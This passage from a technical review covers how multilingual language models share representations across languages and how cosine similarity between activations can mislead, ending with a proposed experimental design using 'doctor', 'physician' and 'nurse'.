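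Results for individual inputs support strong sharing less. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave models the same input in ten languages and recorded which neurons had a positive activation at the last token. They sorted the neurons into those active in all ten languages, in some, in only one, and in none. In BLOOMZ-7B, the model they studied most closely, neurons active in none of the languages were the most common overall.

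Many more neurons were active in all ten languages when the model judged how two sentences relate than when it recalled facts. One possible reason is that a classification task has only a few possible answers, so some of the neurons shared at the last token, just before the model answers, may reflect the answer rather than the meaning of the input. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category for every example, so a neuron that several languages share for one input may be specific to one language for another input.

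Wang and colleagues found that in the upper layers, German had about as many partly shared neurons in common with Chinese as with French, which they present as evidence that sharing doesn't follow language families. It also suggests that these neurons don't depend much on spelling or common vocabulary, since German overlaps far more with French than with Chinese in both. Switching off the neurons active in all ten languages reduced performance by up to 91.6%, so the model clearly relies on them, but their function may be general and have little to do with the meaning of a particular input. Repeating the count with ten unrelated sentences would show how much of the sharing depends on meaning.

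Language-specific processing also seems widespread. In a task that asked for antonyms in several languages, Arora and colleagues found many language-specific neurons throughout the model, and no single neuron that controlled the output language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) similarly concludes that these features are represented "everywhere". One of its tests takes sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and places them after a sentence in one language or another, so that only the context indicates the language.

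The evidence from learned features is more favourable. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features and traced how these influence each other. Willison (2025), summarising the work in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

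In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), from the same group, later measured the overlap between English and French versions of a text by dividing the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. The overlap increased with the length of the text. The last sentences of matching paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer, so the increase wasn't due to features that become active late in any text. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a word on its own, or at the start of a text, may share fewer features with its translation than the same word in a long passage.

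### Moving a concept from one language to another

The similarity between activations might have no effect on what a model does. To test whether a model uses a shared representation, researchers can copy a hidden state from one prompt into another and see how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. For example, the model might have to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the other.

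The model produces its answer at the last token. Dumas and colleagues first copied that token's hidden state from the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, and the result depended on the layer.

| Layer at which they copied the hidden state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the copied state changed the language of the answer but not the concept. The model therefore selects the output language a few layers before the concept.

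They then copied the hidden states of the word itself, replacing those of the French word for "lemon" with those of the German word for "book" from a chosen layer onwards. When they started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so the meaning had moved from the German prompt to the French one. Starting later had no such effect, because the information needed for the answer had already reached the last token.

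This result has two possible explanations. The model might represent the concept separately from its language, or it might represent "the German word for book" and have a way of translating German into Chinese. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts in five input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each language had its own representation, the average should be a muddle. If the languages share a concept, the average should preserve it:

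average hidden state = concept part + average of the language parts

The average worked better than the hidden state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages, not just from reducing noise. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B. A model could also use the averaged states to define the concept about as well as when it was given the word directly.

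The experiment can work well even if translations don't have very similar hidden states, because averaging over languages shrinks the part specific to each language. Suppose every hidden state consists of a concept part of length 1 and a language part of length 2, and all the different parts are perpendicular. The cosine between a word and its translation is then only 0.2, as in the earlier example of one word in two unrelated sentences. Averaging over five languages keeps the concept part but shrinks the language part from 2 to 2/√5, or 0.89. The cosine with the concept part is 0.45 for a single hidden state and 0.75 for the average.

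Other studies have found that some attention heads, which carry out the attention step in parallel, handle several languages. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, largely the same heads affected translation regardless of the language pair, and each head consistently favoured either correct or incorrect translations. This is evidence against a separate mechanism for each pair. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes some heads that copy text one token at a time and others, called "concept induction heads", that copy whole words spanning several tokens. The concept induction heads use representations that the model can also express in other languages.

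Researchers can also change the language separately. According to *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), the output language depends partly on a small set of features in the final layers, and changing those features can switch the output to another language.

These experiments are the best evidence that a model uses a representation of meaning that doesn't depend on a particular word. Their main limitation is that Dumas and colleagues tested a narrow range of simple concepts, with only about 40 source concepts in the first experiment. They also counted any listed translation as correct, such as "magasin" or "boutique" for "shop", so the method can show that the model transferred the idea of a shop, but not whether it distinguishes between near-synonyms.

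### Parallel distributions and bilingual text

All of this is consistent with the view that models learn only how words are distributed. "Dog" and "chien" have different neighbours, but their neighbours are related in the same way. "Dog" occurs near "bark" and "chien" near "aboyer", and "bark" and "aboyer" also occur in corresponding contexts. A model could match the two languages by the overall pattern of these relations, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same city by their street layouts.

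In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that matching structure can be enough to produce similar activations across languages. They generated artificial languages from grammars that share their abstract rules but not the rules that produce the visible symbols. They then worked out how an ideal predictor would process these languages and compared the result with transformers trained on the same data. In both theory and experiment, the languages were most similar in the middle layers, alongside language-specific structure, as in real models. The theory also explains why the similarity increases when the languages are closer and the model is better. Since the artificial languages don't describe anything, the similarity can't come from knowledge of the world outside the text.

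Web pages include dictionaries, language lessons and translated documents, in which "dog" and "chien" occur together. This could be a simpler explanation for why models align languages. Leino and Tiedemann tested how much it matters by varying the share of paired translations in their training text from 0% to 5%. The fully trained models aligned English and Finnish about equally well. Paired translations seemed to speed up the alignment early in training and slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

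The model with 0% may still have seen some bilingual text. Leino and Tiedemann acknowledge that some translations may have remained in the web pages, and 5% of every model's training text came from the same collection of translations, so this model may have read both versions of some sentences, though not side by side. The result makes it unlikely that large amounts of paired text are necessary, but it doesn't rule out a role for a small amount. Parallel distributions also remain a possible explanation, because English and Finnish web pages discuss many of the same things.

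A test that could separate the effect of shared meaning from that of shared contexts would need words that dictionaries treat as translations but that people use differently. *Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) gives the example of the Mandarin "xīn kǔ le", which acknowledges someone's effort. English "worked hard" covers part of its use, but Mandarin speakers also use it to express social rank and a sense of debt. If similar activations depend on words appearing in corresponding contexts, the activations for such pairs should be less similar than those for "dog" and "chien".

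Hsieh and Lian argue that no mapping between languages can preserve both the average meaning of such expressions and the distinctions among their uses. Their position paper offers limited direct evidence. They also define a concept as the set of vectors that a word produces in all its contexts. Under that definition, a difference in use is a difference in meaning, as it was for Harris, so even these pairs could not show that a model represents meaning apart from distribution.

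## How the choice of measurement changes the answer

Two researchers could record the same activations for "doctor", "physician" and "nurse" and disagree about which two words are closest if they measure similarity differently. Besides meaning and context, cosine similarity depends on things such as how common a word is, how many tokens it has and whether a few numbers in its vector are unusually large. If synonyms differ from the comparison words in any of these respects, the measurement can create a false difference in similarity or hide a real one.

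### Vectors that crowd into a narrow cone

If vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the cosine between two random words would average 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found much higher averages in nearly every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors all lie in a narrow cone, so two synonyms with a cosine of 0.95 in GPT-2's last layer could be less alike than two random words.

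Vectors often crowd into similar directions in newer models too. According to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), most pairs of tokens have a positive cosine between their input vectors in almost every model examined. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a small model that isn't a transformer. When cosines are this high, a difference between synonyms and other pairs may show up only in the fifth decimal place.

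Ethayarajh corrected for crowding by subtracting the average cosine of random words in the same layer. This makes layers easier to compare, but it can't change which of two word pairs in a layer is closer, because it lowers both cosines by the same amount. Subtracting the mean vector from each word's vector before calculating the cosine can change which pair is closer, because it can change the angle between one pair more than the other.

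| Word | Original vector | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (11, 2) | (1, 2) |
| physician | (12, 4) | (2, 4) |
| nurse | (9, 2) | (−1, 2) |

With the original vectors, "doctor" has a cosine of 0.999 with "nurse" and 0.990 with "physician". After subtraction, its cosine is 0.60 with "nurse" and 1.00 with "physician", so "physician" is closer.

The mean has to come from a large sample of words. If a researcher subtracted the mean of only three vectors and the resulting vectors had equal lengths, their average cosine would be −0.5 whatever the words meant. Schiekiera and colleagues used the mean of their 5,000 nouns. In one analysis, they predicted the similarities between hidden states from the models' answers and several other measures. The predictions explained 58.7% of the variance in those similarities with the mean subtracted, and 50.3% without.

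### A few dimensions that outweigh the rest

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five dimensions of the hidden state accounted for most of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The most extreme case was layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 model, where one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of that average.

A dimension whose values are large and vary can determine which pairs look similar, whereas a large but constant one would raise every cosine without changing the order of the pairs much. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions, so a cosine can depend mainly on dimensions that have little effect on what a model predicts.

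The most effective correction tested was standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in almost all layers. Subtracting the mean alone did little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also varied greatly. Ranking the numbers in each vector and correlating the ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation.

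After these corrections, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers. Plain cosines may therefore exaggerate the middle layers' advantage, but they can't account for all of it, because Tikhomirova and Wulff found a similar pattern with probes.

The size of the problem depends on the model and the token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but no higher than about 40 in Llama-3-8B. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), extreme values occur mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. A word given to GPT-2 on its own is in the first position, so a test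 on isolated words can make all words look alike.

This problem is milder in neuron activations. *Systematic Outliers* found extreme neuron activations in only a few early and late layers, whereas extreme values in hidden states persisted through the middle of the network. Results about synonyms could therefore differ between neurons and hidden states partly because cosine works better for neurons.

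### Common words and rare words

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's vectors for the same word in two sentences. The cosine tended to be lower for more common words, even when the meaning was the same. Frequency explained 13% of the variance in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among pairs with different meanings. In the tenth of examples with the most common words, people judged that 54% had the same meaning, but a cutoff based on cosine identified only 25%.

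The vectors of common words spread over a larger region, probably because these words appear in more varied contexts during training. Zhou and colleagues took ten vectors for each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Common words also tend to have more senses, but frequency still had an effect after they accounted for number of senses.

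For pairs of different words, frequency explained only 6% of the variance, in the same direction. Correcting for frequency afterwards is difficult. A formula that predicted human ratings from cosine similarity explained 44.3% of their variance, and adding frequency raised this to only 44.6%. Choosing synonyms and comparison words of similar frequency is therefore safer.

Two words can also have similar vectors because they are equally common. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) reports this for static vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, found that the input vectors of Pythia-12B increasingly grouped words of similar frequency as training went on. This effect lowers the similarity of synonyms that differ in frequency, such as "camel" and "dromedary",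 and it could make a common word appear more similar to a common non-synonym than to a rare synonym.

### Spelling, tokens and grammar

Words that share a token also share that token's initial vector. If a tokeniser splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", then "happy" shares a token with its antonym "unhappy" but not with its synonym "glad". The effect can be large, since two uses of the same word have more similar neuron activations than two synonyms do.

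The number of tokens matters if a researcher averages over them. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared direction plus random variation. Averaging cancels some of the variation but leaves the shared direction intact, so longer sequences look more alike. For two unrelated sequences of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

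1 / √[(1 + ρ/m) × (1 + ρ/n)]

where ρ is the strength of the random variation relative to the shared direction. If ρ is 1, two unrelated one-token words have an expected cosine of 0.50, and two unrelated words of two tokens each have 0.67. Tokenisers are more likely to split rare words, so averaging could make rare synonyms look closer than they are.

The formula is only a rough guide for words, because it treats the tokens as independent. Mitra and Kumar tested it on longer texts. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio between a sentence and its translation explained 23% of the variance in their cosine for English and French, and 33% for English and German. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes a similar problem with document vectors, where a dependence on length produced an apparent trend over time.

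Mitra and Kumar recommend a measure that compares whole sets of token vectors, so it isn't suitable for a single pair of words. Subtracting the mean vector should help, since the shared direction causes the effect. Researchers can also choose words that are one token long, or use only a word's last token, as Li and Subramani did, though "physician" and "musician" could end in the same token.

Grammar affects similarity too. Li and Subramani used probes to identify features such as plural and past tense with 90% to 100% accuracy in nearly every layer of the English models. Papadimitriou and Prince found that input vectors partly reflect part of speech. So "doctors" and "physician" may be less similar than "doctor" and "physician" only because "doctors" is plural.

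Digutsch and Kosinski's scene pairs and action pairs both link words that belong together, but the scene pairs scored higher. Part of speech might also explain some of this gap, since scene pairs such as "restaurant" and "wine" consist of two nouns, while action pairs such as "scrub" and "dishes" combine a verb with a noun.

### Whether cosine measures anything definite

Rescaling a model's dimensions can change its cosines without changing its predictions, so a cosine may partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how large this effect can be in simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which take dot products between user vectors and film vectors.

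Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. When the penalty applied to the product of the two sets of vectors, the scale of each dimension remained arbitrary. One choice of scale gave every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0 without changing any recommendation. When the penalty applied to each set separately, the cosines were unique, but they may still not be the best measure of similarity.

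Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they didn't test any. The cosines in language models aren't meaningless, because they correlate with human ratings. But a result that disappears after standardisation may depend on an arbitrary scale. One way to avoid the problem is to compare the model's next-word probabilities after each word, since rescaling the dimensions in this way doesn't change them.

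### Why controlling for context is so difficult

Researchers can match words for frequency, length and grammar fairly directly. Distributional similarity is harder to match, because any measure of it captures only part of the information in a word's contexts.

Suppose a researcher uses regression to predict activation similarity from two measures, the cosine between fastText vectors and human ratings of similarity in meaning. The ratings could improve the prediction even if activation similarity depended only on the contexts in which words appear, so an improvement wouldn't show that the language model represents meaning beyond those contexts.

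Assume that activation similarity equals true distributional similarity, that ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with it, and that fastText has a correlation of 0.7. If the errors in fastText are unrelated to the ratings, fastText and the ratings have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With all three measures on a standard scale, the regression gives the ratings a weight of

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.42) / (1 − 0.42²) = 0.37

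The correct weight is 0, because meaning has no effect of its own in this example. The ratings still get a positive weight because they contain distributional information that fastText missed. The table shows how this weight changes with the quality of the corpus measure.

| Correlation of the corpus measure with true distributional similarity | Weight the regression gives to meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
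| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| No corpus measure | 0.60 |

More data won't solve the problem. The psychologists Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni showed in 2016 that a larger sample makes a false effect of this kind more likely to be statistically significant.

In a regression by Schiekiera and colleagues, fastText vectors, BERT's vectors and the average of the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance in a model's hidden-state similarities. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%. Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that the answers contain information specific to that model. They may be right, but that information could still be distributional, because fastText captures only part of what text contains. Its vectors match the SimLex-999 ratings much less closely than the vectors Xu and colleagues obtained from LLaMA3-70B, which also learned from text.

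#### Matching doesn't remove the problem

Instead of using regression, a researcher could choose synonyms and non-synonyms with the same corpus similarity. Suppose true distributional similarity averages 0.8 for synonyms and 0.6 for members of the same category, and half the variance in the corpus measure within each group is error. A pair's true similarity is then likely to be about halfway between its measured value and the average for its group:

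- A synonym pair measured at 0.7 has an expected true similarity of 0.75.
- A category pair measured at 0.7 has an expected true similarity of 0.65.

The two pairs have the same measured similarity, but the synonyms still have more similar distributions. The category pair would need a measured similarity of 0.9 to have an expected true similarity of 0.75. A comparison is therefore more convincing if the synonyms have more similar activations even though the non-synonyms have a much higher corpus similarity.

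Experiments can show that a model captures more than a particular measure of context, such as counts of neighbouring words, but not that it captures more than its training text contains. Everything in a text-only model comes from that text, apart from its random starting weights and the design of its network and training. A perfect measure of all the information in the text would therefore leave very little for meaning to explain.

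### Dictionaries and ratings as measures of meaning

Measures of meaning have errors too. WordNet either lists two words as synonyms or doesn't, so it can't show that one pair is closer in meaning than another. Its coverage is also uneven. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, only 251 of the 407 test words had a WordNet synonym that occurred often enough in the labelled sentences, and verbs made up a larger share of those 251 than of the other 156.

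Human ratings depend on the instructions and on which sense of a word the rater thinks of. More fundamentally, lexicographers and raters learned many of their words from how other people use them. Their judgements therefore aren't independent of the contexts in which words appear, so a correlation with ratings can't separate meaning from use.

Random errors in measuring how similar words are in meaning usually make the effect of meaning look smaller, but errors in measuring how often words share contexts in a corpus can make it look larger. A study with both kinds of error could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of meaning.

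### A fairer test

No comparison can avoid all of these problems, but the following design would deal with most of them.

1. **Choose several hundred triples.** Each consists of a target, a synonym and a non-synonym with a similar distribution. The synonym and non-synonym should match in frequency, number of tokens, part of speech and number of senses, and in how much spelling they share with the target.
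2. **Measure corpus similarity in several ways.** These should include narrow and wide windows and how often the words occur together. Some of the triples should have a non-synonym that scores well above the synonym.
3. **Use the same sentences for all three words.** The sentences should come in equal numbers from texts that originally contained each word. The text before the word should make its sense clear, and the word should never come first.
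4. **Record hidden states and neuron activations separately, at several layers.** The means and standard deviations for standardisation should come from thousands of other tokens. Reporting plain cosines, standardised cosines and rank correlations would show whether the answer depends on the measure.
5. **Repeat the measurements before training.** An untrained model shows how much similarity comes from shared tokens and sentences. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of rare words keep traces of their random starting values, so the best baseline is the same model's first saved version. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published versions from many stages of training.
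6. **Change the activations and observe the predictions.** Two vectors can be similar in ways that don't matter to the model, as the dominant dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet show.

#### Doctor, physician and nurse

The words "doctor", "physician" and "nurse" show how hard the first step is. All three are singular nouns for people who work in medicine, but "physician" is rarer than "doctor", and "doctor" and "nurse" often occur together. A less common profession, such as "pharmacist", might be a better match for "physician". "Doctor" and "nurse" can also be verbs, but putting "the" before them rules this out.

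All three words fit "After the operation, the family thanked the…". In BERT, later words also affect the hidden state, so the researcher would need to check that all three words fit with the text that follows too.

Suppose the measurements gave the following invented results.

| Measurement | doctor / physician | doctor / nurse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus similarity | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
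| Hidden states in layer 16, before training | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Hidden states in layer 16, after training | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Neuron activations in layer 16, after training | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Before training, "doctor" has a cosine of 0.41 with both "physician" and "nurse" because the words are in the same sentence. After training, the hidden state of "doctor" is closer to that of "physician" than to that of "nurse", but the two pairs have almost equally similar neuron activations. If this pattern held on average over hundreds of triples, the claim that synonyms produce more similar activations would be true of the hidden states in that layer but not clearly true of its neurons.

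The corpus similarities would still not rule out an explanation based on context. The measured similarity is higher for "doctor" and "nurse" than for "doctor" and "physician", but under the matching assumptions above, the expected true similarity is 0.67 for "doctor" and "nurse" and 0.75 for "doctor" and "physician".

A researcher could replace the hidden state of "doctor" in layer 16 with that of "physician" or "nurse" and measure how much the next-word probabilities change. They would compare each replacement with random changes of the same size to the "doctor" state. If "physician" altered the predictions less than a random change of equal size, the model's predictions would be relatively insensitive to the difference between the two synonyms.

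A further test would remove from the hidden state of "doctor" the direction in which both "doctor" and "physician" differ from "nurse". If the model then stopped favouring continuations that suit a doctor better than a nurse, it had been using what the synonyms share. Removing a random direction should not have this effect.
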